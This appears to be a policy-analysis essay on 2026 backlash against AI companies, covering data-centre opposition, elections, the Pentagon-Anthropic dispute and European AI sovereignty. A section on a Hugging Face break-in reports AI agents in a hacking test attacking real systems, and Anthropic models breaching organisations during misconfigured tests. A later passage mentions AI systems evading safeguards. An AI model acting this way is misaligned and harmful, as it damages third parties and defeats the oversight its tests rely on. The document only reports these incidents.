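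Survey respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. An American can support bombing an imaginary country without risking a war, and a German can support international AI rules without paying more for a chatbot. In Falk and colleagues' bargaining experiment, players who rejected an unfair offer lost their own share. An experiment on AI could similarly offer participants a free service from the dominant company and measure how much of their participation fee they would give up to use a smaller competitor's instead.

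Dependence is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Participants can forget an invented company as soon as they finish the survey, but a hospital that relied on a real company would have to keep dealing with it.

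## Actions by communities and governments against AI companies

A town that rejects a data centre gives up tax revenue, and a government that drops an AI supplier gives up software it was using. These losses make such decisions better evidence of commitment than survey answers. But their causes are harder to identify, because AI companies differ in size, products and politics, and any of these differences could explain a decision.

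### How much construction opponents have stopped

Most reports of blocked data centres rely on one of two counts. Data Center Watch, maintained by an analyst at 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* classes a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Heatmap Pro, a data service from the climate news site Heatmap, publishes a narrower count, of projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition.

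| Period | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | Value of those projects | Cancelled (Heatmap Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | no annual figure | no annual figure | 6 |
| 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | at least 25 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | more than 20 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | no figure |

The cancellation figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Fortune (2026) also gives the 2025 figure, along with Data Center Watch's total for that year. The other figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The fall in the second quarter might mean that opposition has peaked, or that developers now avoid hostile places.

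A few very large projects account for most of the dollar value of blocked and delayed data center projects. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered the period through March 2025, counted $18 billion of blocked projects, but $14 billion of that was a single proposal in Arizona by the developer Tract. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, with the mayor's support. One Virginia project made up more than half of the $46 billion of delayed projects.

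Data Center Watch acknowledges that opposition is only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the world's data centres due to open in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, about 4% of what analysts expect American data centres to need in 2035. Opponents have cost some developers a lot of money, but the industry still added a record amount of capacity in 2025.

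The number of opposition groups is even less certain. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that it had risen from 396 to 833 in three months, but a month earlier Fortune had given a figure of 188. Totals like these depend heavily on what counts as a group.

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 attackers targeted the homes of Sam Altman and of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Nobody was hurt. Such attacks are rare, and they are a poor guide to why millions of other people dislike the industry.

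### Whether it matters who is building

In Data Center Watch's first report, all six developers of blocked projects were property or infrastructure firms, such as Diode Ventures and Provident Realty Advisors, that few residents would have heard of. Residents complained about noise, tall buildings, water and home values. If they mainly resented dominant companies, they should have opposed these firms less strongly.

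Famous companies have met similar resistance. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. In King George County, also in Virginia, a newly elected board reopened an agreement with Amazon that the previous board had approved. The harm explanation fits both groups of projects, because a data centre's noise does not depend on who owns it.

However, the report lists only projects that people opposed, so it can't show whether Amazon is more likely to meet opposition than an unknown developer. Residents may also suspect that a large technology company is behind an unfamiliar name. In Culpeper County, Virginia, the applicant was Culpeper Acquisitions, but reports suggested that the eventual user might be Google or Meta. A better study would compare similar projects in similar towns to see whether opposition was stronger where the developer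 had named a famous customer.

Developers' conduct seems to have made some disputes worse. Opponents in Cascade Locks, Oregon, questioned the developer's credibility as well as the effect on their electricity rates, and voters recalled two officials who had backed the project. The chair of the King George board accused Amazon of hiring a firm to look for damaging information about people. But residents there had already objected to the strain on local infrastructure, so the alleged behaviour did not start the dispute.

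Some local governments have acted before any company arrived. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Independence County, Arkansas, has banned new data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed one. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns. With no applicant to react to, these governments might have expected harm from any data centre, or wanted to make the rules before a powerful company could press them for a quick decision.

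Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centres have become a proxy for AI itself, and that the dispute is about whether elected governments or a few executives will control the technology. It relies mostly on statements by senators and journalists, which are better evidence of how politicians interpret the disputes than of what residents want.

A dispute in Saline, Michigan, supports Brookings' case better. Fortune reports that residents voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later anyway. Anyone who already disliked the project because of its noise could now also resent that the vote had made no difference. The power to override residents may therefore add to resentment that began with an expected harm.

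If people oppose data centers mainly because they expect harm, developers should be able to reduce opposition by changing their plans. DC Blox withdrew a proposal near Richmond, Virginia, after complaints about noise and appearance. It later proposed a single-storey building a third of the size, farther from homes and behind a storage facility. Data Center Watch thought the new version might still provoke opposition. Companies elsewhere have offered to pay for the power supply they need. It would be useful to know whether towns that received such offers became less hostile than those that did not.

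### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt the construction of large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts for up to a year and applies to facilities that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). State officials will not issue these facilities discretionary environmental permits unless they had considered the application complete before the order. The halt will end when the officials finish writing common standards for the effects of data centres.

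Hochul cited utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents as reasons for the order. *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026) reports that earlier in the year she had told regulators to make data centres pay more for energy or supply their own. The order's threshold is based on electricity use, so a bank's data centre would face the same ban as OpenAI's. A company could also comply with the new standards without losing any of its share of the AI market. Both features suggest that the order is a response to harm from data centres rather than to the dominance of AI companies.

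But a governor who halts construction needs reasons that environmental and energy regulators have the power to act on, and these don't include a company having too much power. Hochul was also running for re-election, and the legislature had passed its own moratorium bill five weeks earlier, with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts. Her stated reasons may therefore be narrower than those of the voters she hoped to please.

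The order is unlikely to weaken the largest companies much. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, expects the order to push investment into other states. Some of those states are also becoming less welcoming. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. The Republican governor of Texas ordered a pause in grid connections and an audit.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

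Voters in ten states considered local data-centre measures in November, and those in Ohio often backed restrictions by wide margins. In Sunbury, 79% voted to ban large facilities, and in Perry, 87% approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Residents told its reporter that they were already struggling with electricity bills, and also raised noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy.

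Barry Blankenship started an opposition group in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two projects near his home. He described the results as proof that people could beat money and "big tech". A voter could easily have had both local projects and powerful companies in mind.

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common type of measure in the Midwest was a cap on electrical demand, usually 25 megawatts. Such a cap addresses harm directly. Other measures required public approval for new projects. These fit the structural explanation better, because they would give residents a say in whether a company could build a data centre but would not make it any quieter or cheaper to supply. Yet the one local measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would only have required public hearings before large industrial projects were approved, according to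 Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Restrictions could even help companies that already have data centres. State law often protects approved projects, and National Law Review predicts that existing sites will face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Restrictions may therefore be a poor way to weaken the dominant companies, though few voters have probably considered the effect on rents.

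The votes for candidates are harder to interpret. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and defeated him. But Democrats also won in many places for reasons unrelated to AI. Engadget reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, far more than the 1% of votes that Buchanan thought AI had driven. Most of the difference is probably because voters can consider many issues major factors but usually have only one main issue. Before the elections, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that the issue consistently decided who won.

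Campaign spending offers a comparison between companies, because the two main AI funding networks took opposite sides on regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| Network | Position on AI rules | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, linked to Anthropic | Stricter | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
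| Leading the Future, linked to OpenAI's president | Lighter | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so these results don't show that voters preferred its policies. In a closer contest, it spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First, funded by people who wanted AI regulated, spent $15 million supporting him.

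Supporters of lighter rules did worse in competitive races in November. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI industry groups, counted together, had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, and the count can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of cryptocurrency.

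The networks seem to have thought their support could be a liability. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to Miller and colleagues, both Leading the Future and Public First largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. If voters had objected only to companies that opposed regulation, Public First would have had less reason to stop.

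OpenAI's employees distinguished between kinds of political conduct. After the Bores race, many of them objected to Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he dropped a planned $25 million donation. They worked for one of the most powerful AI companies and had no obvious reason to resent its power, so the character explanation fits their protest well, though employees are not typical of the public.

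### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A government can also turn against one AI company while still buying from its competitors. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

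In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" wording to the department's AI contracts within 180 days. In late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept this wording, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. The Pentagon confirmed the designation in early March, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

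Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The January memorandum supports his account of the original demand, because it applied to every AI supplier. Elected officials can also reasonably argue that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Pettit's argument about the kindly master applies with the roles reversed, since a military that relied on Claude would depend on the good will of Anthropic's managers.

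Within hours of the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department for classified work. Altman said the agreement included similar limits on domestic surveillance and the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, which left less for the company to decide. If officials had objected to the limits themselves, they should have rejected OpenAI's too, so the agreement fits the view that they objected to a company veto.

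The punishment is harder to explain that way. The department could have ended its contract and bought from someone else. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, made this point when she temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She noted that the department's own records included complaints about Anthropic's hostile manner in the press, and concluded that the government was probably retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. Trump had also attacked Anthropic as a left-wing company.

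On 8 April, by contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither ruling was a final decision on the case.

The most likely explanation is that officials would have demanded the new terms from any supplier, but punished Anthropic so severely because of its politics and public defiance. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't settle this, because the companies also had different relations with Trump's party. Miller and colleagues report that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in this election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. A company with OpenAI's connections and Anthropic's contract terms would have been a better comparison.

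### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

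In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. A Brookings article published on 7 July, four days before the attack began, had already quoted his warning about the unprecedented capital, information and political power of "a handful of companies". His concern about the industry's power came before the breach, which gave him a specific company to investigate. Culpepper and Lee expect scandals to work this way, although they were writing about public opinion and Hawley is only one politician.

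On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had also breached three organisations, during badly configured security tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. The Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI, while Hawley's inquiry concerned only OpenAI's breach. He may have singled out OpenAI because its breach was more serious or better known. OpenAI also used more computing power than Anthropic, and its greater power may have been part of the reason.

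### Police software in Germany

People may oppose a government's use of AI because of the government, the supplier, or both. Since 2017, police in the German state of Hesse have used software from the American company Palantir to search and connect data from many police files. Hamburg passed a law allowing its police to use a similar system, but they did not start using one.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the states of Hesse and Hamburg in a case brought by the Society for Civil Rights, a civil-liberties group. It held that their laws let the police analyse personal data with too few limits on when and how. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

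Hamburg makes this an unusually good comparison because no company was supplying the software there and nobody had been harmed by its use. The court still objected to the power Hamburg's law gave the police, so neither Palantir's character nor harm from the software could have been the reason. The judges were concerned with what the police might do, which is close to Pettit's idea of domination. But they were applying the constitution, so their ruling is weak evidence of what ordinary Germans resented.

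The political argument that followed was more about the supplier. In 2025 the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir before the state's police law allowed the use of its software. Opponents criticised the company's American ownership and the politics of its co-founder, Peter Thiel, as well as the power of the police. The state parliament changed the law that November.

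Replacing Palantir with a German company would address the complaints about Thiel and about dependence on the United States. The police would still have the same access to people's data, so any remaining objections would be to the power of the state.

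## Government responses to American and Chinese leadership in AI

A German state that objects to Palantir can look for a German supplier of police software, but no European company sold anything comparable to Mythos, the model Anthropic showed to selected partners in April 2026. Over the next few months, several governments gained, lost and regained access to Mythos. Many of them also joined groupings led by the United States or China.

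### Limited access in April

Anthropic said Mythos was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It released the model first to a small group so that they could fix their systems. Antena 3, a Romanian news channel citing Politico, said that Anthropic's closest partners were 12 technology companies, all based in the United States. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received access.

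Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its evaluation, but most other European agencies had little or no access. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had been in contact with Anthropic for weeks but still had not tested the model. A spokesman for the Dutch agency said it was hard to verify the real effect of the weaknesses without technical details.

Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, was already raising concerns about sovereignty. She asked whether such powerful tools would be available on the open market at all, and said the answer mattered for national and European security. The US government had not yet refused anyone access, and Anthropic had a defensible reason to be careful with a model that could help hackers, so her concern fits the structural explanation quite well. But Anthropic's conduct may also have mattered, because it chose only American companies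 as its closest partners, and including a few European ones might have caused less alarm.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026), reports that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries around the start of June. The new users had access for less than two weeks.

### The order of 12 June

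On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

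In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public that month. After Anthropic negotiated, the administration lifted the restrictions on both companies but kept the power to reimpose them.

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the order had little to do with other countries. In his view, the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, the allies suffered from carelessness rather than hostility. They could still blame the administration, but a friendlier attitude towards Europe would not have been enough to protect them.

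European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The following week, Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined G7 leaders for a working meal to discuss the episode. Because the United States belongs to the G7, the group was a poor place to organise resistance to an American order.

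### What was already under way

Regnier also called the order a "further illustration" of Europe's need for technological sovereignty, which implies that the Commission had already reached this conclusion. The dates of the main measures support him:

| Measure | Date | Relation to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Canada commits C$2 billion to computing capacity for AI | April 2024 | Before |
| EU announces a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing sites | February 2025 | Before |
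| Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announce a partnership | April 2026 | Before |
| Commission adopts its Technological Sovereignty Package | By 25 June 2026 | Mostly prepared before |
| EU signs Pax Silica | 23 June 2026 | After |
| Commission publishes a plan on cybersecurity and AI | 7 July 2026 | After |
| EU invites bids for the computing sites | July 2026 | After, under the 2025 plan |

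Governments had decided on most of the money and legislation before June. Companies had also begun to invest in alternatives. The German retail group Schwarz promised $600 million to support the Cohere partnership, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had led a $2 billion investment in the French developer Mistral the previous September. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, attributes much of the urgency to a sense, especially since Donald Trump's re-election, that America's interests no longer match those of its allies.

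Canada committed its C$2 billion while Joe Biden was president, so dislike of Trump can't have been the original motive, though it may have made later spending easier to justify. Canada also wanted a share of a growing industry, as it would have under any American president.

The clearest change after the order was in what the Commission said it wanted to build. In its July plan, the Commission said that Europe must develop "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). It also warned of depending on systems that "others can suddenly switch off". This gives some support to the access-denial hypothesis, but a plan is a much weaker commitment than a budget. The EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028, will be better evidence of whether the order changed the EU's priorities.

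### European firms' reliance on American suppliers

European legislation has so far done little to push out American suppliers. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would directly affect only purchases by public bodies. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe says that even for those purchases, foreign cloud companies could almost always compete if they showed that their services protected European interests.

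European companies also kept buying American technology. In May, the French defence company Thales agreed with Google Cloud to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and Telefónica signed a similar agreement for Spain. The software company SAP argued in June that fully local infrastructure might be neither feasible nor desirable. The EU depends on suppliers outside the bloc for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. If it were balancing strongly against the United States, it would be trying to reduce that share quickly, even at considerable cost.

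But a company's purchases are an imperfect guide to its country's interests. A manufacturer that switches to a weaker European model bears all the disadvantages of switching, while everyone benefits from having a European supplier large enough to compete. Wohlforth and colleagues described the same problem in coalitions against a leading state. Some firms might welcome a rule that made all their competitors switch too.

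Several large firms use AI suppliers from more than one country. Siemens uses American and European models along with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and Renault uses Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. This limits the damage if one supplier cuts them off, without giving up the best models.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Its members cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI requires. By August 2026 Pax Silica had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

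ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany and Greece signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June. This was eleven days after the order on Anthropic's models. The EU had attended the initiative's launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, so it had probably been considering membership for months. It could still have postponed the ceremony in protest, but the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty.

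Governments may also join Pax Silica because they fear being excluded. When India joined, some commentators there described it as a club whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A government that believed this would have reason to join even if it distrusted the United States.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure was a shared task, and planned working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The declaration is not binding and provides no money. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* reported on 16 November that the EU had not yet signed, although the Italian newspaper La Repubblica expected it to do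 so within days. The European Commission had objected to the declaration's vague definitions, its reference to superintelligence and its possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate.

### China's organisation and the call for control

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders included three European countries (Russia, Belarus and Serbia), three Latin American countries (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela), 12 from Asia and 10 from Africa, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, also names Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance, so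 it offers members a say in rules more than access to chips.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a third initiative, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with the support of 20 countries and the EU. They asked companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems reached certain capability levels. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not define those levels.

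The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

The table shows which of the main participants had joined each initiative by mid-November. For the September call, it counts only the first signatories, because the call remained open to others.

| | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | September call | WAICO |
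|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | No | Yes |
| Britain, India, Japan, South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Considering it |
| EU, Germany | Yes | Not yet | Yes | No |
| Finland, Norway | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Many governments evidently want American chips but do not accept American views on regulation. At least eight members of Pax Silica signed the September call. In June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, had said that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity and not as something to restrict, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

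The signatories' stated reasons for the call concerned harm more than dominance. The call mentions AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country supported it because AI's risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But the signatories also worried about a widening gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which is closer to a complaint about concentrated power.

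Germany signed without having tested Mythos, while Britain, which had tested it in April, did not sign. The June order shut out both countries, so resentment of exclusion does not easily explain the difference. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to lead work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), so he may have preferred his own initiative.

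Middle powers have also started to work together on a smaller scale. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on computing, military AI and safety testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Both countries belong to Pax Silica and neither committed any money, so the agreement does little to offset American power.

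### Balancing, hedging or bandwagoning

One action can mean different things towards each leading country, so the table classifies it separately for the United States and China.

| Conduct | Towards the United States | Towards China |
|---|---|---|
| EU signs Pax Silica | Bandwagoning | Mild balancing |
| EU funds its own AI computing sites | Hedging | Hedging |
| 20 countries and the EU call for control of frontier AI | Possible soft balancing | Possible soft balancing |
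| Kazakhstan joins both blocs | Hedging | Hedging |
| Russia joins WAICO | Soft balancing | Bandwagoning |
| A joint frontier model (proposed only) | Balancing | Balancing |

Several of these labels depend on motives. Under Brooks and Wohlforth's strict definition, the September call would be soft balancing only if the signatories were trying to protect themselves from American or Chinese power. If they mainly feared accidents, they might have made the same demands even if a dozen countries had been equally strong. The EU's computing sites would count as balancing if they were large enough to support a rival to the leading American developers. At present they are only a partial alternative, so hedging fits better.

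The only clear case of balancing against the United States by its allies is a project that nobody has started.

### Kazakhstan in both blocs

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, supported China's plan for a global AI organisation in September 2025 (Usmanova, 2025, *Kazakhstan backs China's push for global AI cooperation organization*). In late June 2026, his AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO, and in September Tokayev signed the call for control of frontier AI. Kazakhstan was the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

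Kazakhstan gets its most important AI technology from the United States. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models build on models that Meta published. It is also working with an American developer on plans for a $10 billion data-centre complex that would use about 100,000 advanced chips. In return it can offer critical minerals, cheap electricity and a trade route across the Caspian Sea. The government expects investment, technology transfer and new industries such as battery production, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*.

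China borders Kazakhstan and is an important investor there. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. According to Akorda, the presidential website, Tokayev said in Shanghai that Alatau, a new digital city, would try to attract technology companies "first of all, from China".

China's support would not fully protect Kazakhstan if the United States refused to license chip exports. The first supercomputer was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence, a delay that began before Trump returned to office. Membership of WAICO is useful because it gives Kazakhstan a say in the rules and helps it stay on good terms with Beijing, but it would not supply the missing chips if Washington refused licences for the new complex.

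Hedging is also becoming harder. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported in September that Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay in both groups. According to Business Standard, the State Department has said publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision. This position is similar to the one in a draft letter that Reuters reported in August. Kazakhstan would lose more chips by leaving Pax Silica than by leaving the other group, but it shares a long border with China.

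Kazakhstan shows little sign of resenting the United States or China. It relies on oil for about half of its exports and wants new industries. Tokayev complained about dependence when he told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", but he named no country. He treated the United States and China in much the same way, although one has an elected government and the other is a one-party state, as the structural explanation would predict. But his own government is authoritarian, so he may care less than a German chancellor would about how China is governed.

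### Build, bargain or refuse the race

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a research paper from February 2026, before Mythos appeared, suggested four strategies for middle powers: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the leading countries, sharing sovereignty with others, or hedging by using AI from several places. Since the June order, the debate has focused more on whether middle powers need a frontier model of their own.

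Leicht estimates that such a model would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would buy and house about 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips or their equivalent, which would use 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. About $25 billion more would buy existing companies for their staff and technology. He thinks these figures are probably the right order of magnitude but could be well off. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders.

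The project would cost the founders $125 billion a year, about half a percent of their combined economic output, which is expensive but possible. Keeping them together might be harder. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members investment or exemptions from export controls if they leave. He therefore proposes that each member commit most of its contribution in advance, in a form it cannot take back. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American protection.

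The project would also need the American government's consent for its largest purchase, because Nvidia is an American company. Leicht is usually sceptical of attempts to catch up, and he invites readers who share his doubts to read the plan as proof that it would never work.

The June order divided European researchers in the same way. Konrad Rieck, of the Technical University of Berlin, said Europe needed to develop and run its own capable models because others could shut off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable. He wanted contracts for access, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

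Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, said Mistral had fallen far behind over two years and that Europe lacked the necessary data centres and electricity. Mistral has since released a model that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, according to Business Standard, but this does not show it can catch the American leaders.

A country can bargain with Washington only if it has something Washington needs. The best European example is ASML's machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that such leverage is useful in almost every plausible future, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheaper ones. If the gap closes, a country could use an inexpensive open model and would have less need to bargain or build its own.

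Leicht also prefers bargaining, but he doubts that any economic interest constrains the present administration. If he is right, and the problem is this administration's character, an agreement might work under another president. But if the problem is American power, Europe needs leverage that would still work when a president has strong reasons to cut Europe off. ASML's machines might provide that leverage, but using them as a threat would damage one of Europe's most valuable companies.

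Other governments would rather change how AI is developed than compete to lead it. Canada is putting C$150 million into work by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on safer systems. Leicht thinks such alternative approaches are unlikely to succeed, since a developer with far more computing power would probably find any breakthrough first. The institution that the September signatories proposed could not inspect American or Chinese developers without those governments' cooperation. The signatories could bar untested models from their own markets, but they would then give up the access that many of them were alarmed to lose in June.

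### The same states facing two leaders

After 12 June, the EU joined an American initiative aimed largely at China instead of moving closer to China, as would be expected if governments simply resisted whichever country had the most power over their AI. Apart from Kazakhstan, no member of Pax Silica had joined WAICO by late October, although the United States had cut them off and China had not.

China's character could explain this, but so could Europe's need for American military protection and advanced chips. Type of government alone does not divide the blocs neatly. Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, joined WAICO, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, joined Pax Silica. Security ties and access to American technology seem to predict membership better.

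Governments want alternatives to both American and Chinese AI, which is easier to explain by the two countries' power than by their character or by security. European computing sites would reduce dependence on suppliers from both, and Canada began investing in its own capacity when the United States had a friendlier president. Character and security may instead affect which of the two countries governments side with until they have alternatives.

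The way governments and companies use Chinese models supports part of this. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Business Standard that Japan, a close American ally, would not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses. Saudi Arabia buys Nvidia chips, but the Saudi company Humain has built a platform on an open Chinese model. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it even if Beijing objects, so using one creates less dependence than renting access to an American model. But these models are also cheap, and users may care more about price than about who could cut them off.

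China's more welcoming approach is weak evidence of how it would act with more leverage. Its embassy in Washington said that major countries should not own AI, and WAICO has not asked members to leave Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of Brookings explained that Beijing has to court other countries because Washington already has a powerful network of allies. If Chinese chips became as hard to replace as Nvidia's, Beijing could start attaching conditions too, and Kazakhstan would then be under pressure from both suppliers to choose between them.
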